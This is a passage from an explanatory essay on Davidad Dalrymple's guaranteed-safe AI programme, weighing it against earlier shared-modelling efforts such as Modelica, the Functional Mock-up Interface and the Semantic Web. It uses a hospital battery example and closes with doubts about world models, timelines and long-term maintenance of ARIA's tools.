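Engineers have tried to build a universal modelling language before. The designers of Modelica, first released in 1997, wanted it to replace several competing languages for physical systems. A Modelica component consists of equations, and connecting two electrical components makes their voltages equal and their currents add up to zero. Connecting the battery to the wards' equipment would give the 40 amperes at 50 volts calculated earlier. Engineers use Modelica for systems such as cars, buildings and power stations.

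Modelica succeeded within its field but did not replace the other languages. Many companies kept their existing tools, and in 2010 a European project published a standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface, which lets one program run a model that another has exported. More than a hundred tools now support it. In practice, this is the alternative to a shared language, and it works well for simulation. However, an exported model may be compiled code that nobody outside the company can read, and the interface passes numbers between programs but not proofs. Modelica has no way to state that a probability must be at most 0.1, and its official specification is written largely in English prose.

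Dalrymple gives the Semantic Web as an example of a meta-ontology. Tim Berners-Lee promoted it from around 2000 as a way to publish data that programs could combine. Every fact has three parts, such as "battery 12", "supplies" and "ward 3", and anyone may define new terms. It found uses in biology, libraries and Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. But people didn't define their terms alike. Among ordinary websites, the most widespread success is schema.org, a common vocabulary that the large search companies launched in 2011.

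The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose the grid company counts an outage from the first flicker, while the hospital counts a power cut from the moment its battery takes over. If a modeller declares the two terms identical, the model counts every outage as a power cut, including the many that last less than a second. The hospital's average power cut then looks far too short, even though the model breaks no rule of composition. Codd's tables have the same limitation. Dalrymple's thesis, written more than fifty years after Codd's paper, lists among its possible applications the kind of data integration that people still do by hand to avoid mistakes.

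Defenders of the programme can reasonably reply that matching vocabularies used to take too much human work and AI systems can now do most of it, although people still have to check the matches that a proof relies on. They can also point out that neither Modelica nor the Semantic Web had to support proofs about whole systems. If two simulators interpret a connection slightly differently, engineers may get a slightly wrong number and notice it in tests, but a proof that spans two interpretations is invalid. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI therefore have a stronger reason than earlier projects had to agree on what models mean, but no comparable reason to make everyone write in one notation.

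### Doubts about the models and the schedule

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, doubted that anyone could become confident enough in a world model to rely on it. The method seemed to him only to move the uncertainty from the AI system to the model.

Dalrymple replied that the best engineering designs, such as a computer chip with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to understand in full, while the best scientific theories are short. A superintelligent system could therefore produce an incomprehensible design with an incomprehensible proof, as long as the proof rested on scientific assumptions that people could just about audit. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing them with help from AI. The model would also only have to support proofs of claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once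 is below 1%", rather than predict the future in detail.

This answer is good for the physics of the battery but weaker for the rest of the hospital model, which depends on how often the supply returns within an hour, whether staff plug in the ambulance and how many patients need ventilators. No short theory provides these facts, and they have caused most of the difficulties with the battery example.

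The schedule is another problem. Dalrymple estimated in 2022 that the whole approach would take five to ten years, and recalls that the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy thought 30 to 60 years more likely. Dalrymple now says that the method would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying extremely dangerous AI. He still thinks the tools could be useful, because AI systems with good aims could use them to prove things to one another and cooperate against systems that lack such aims.

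If the tools do arrive at the end of 2027, the programme funding them will end at the same time. Modelica has had an association to maintain its language and libraries since 2000. Ammann lists similar support for ARIA's tools, including maintenance, documentation, standards and a community of contributors, among the programme's open questions.
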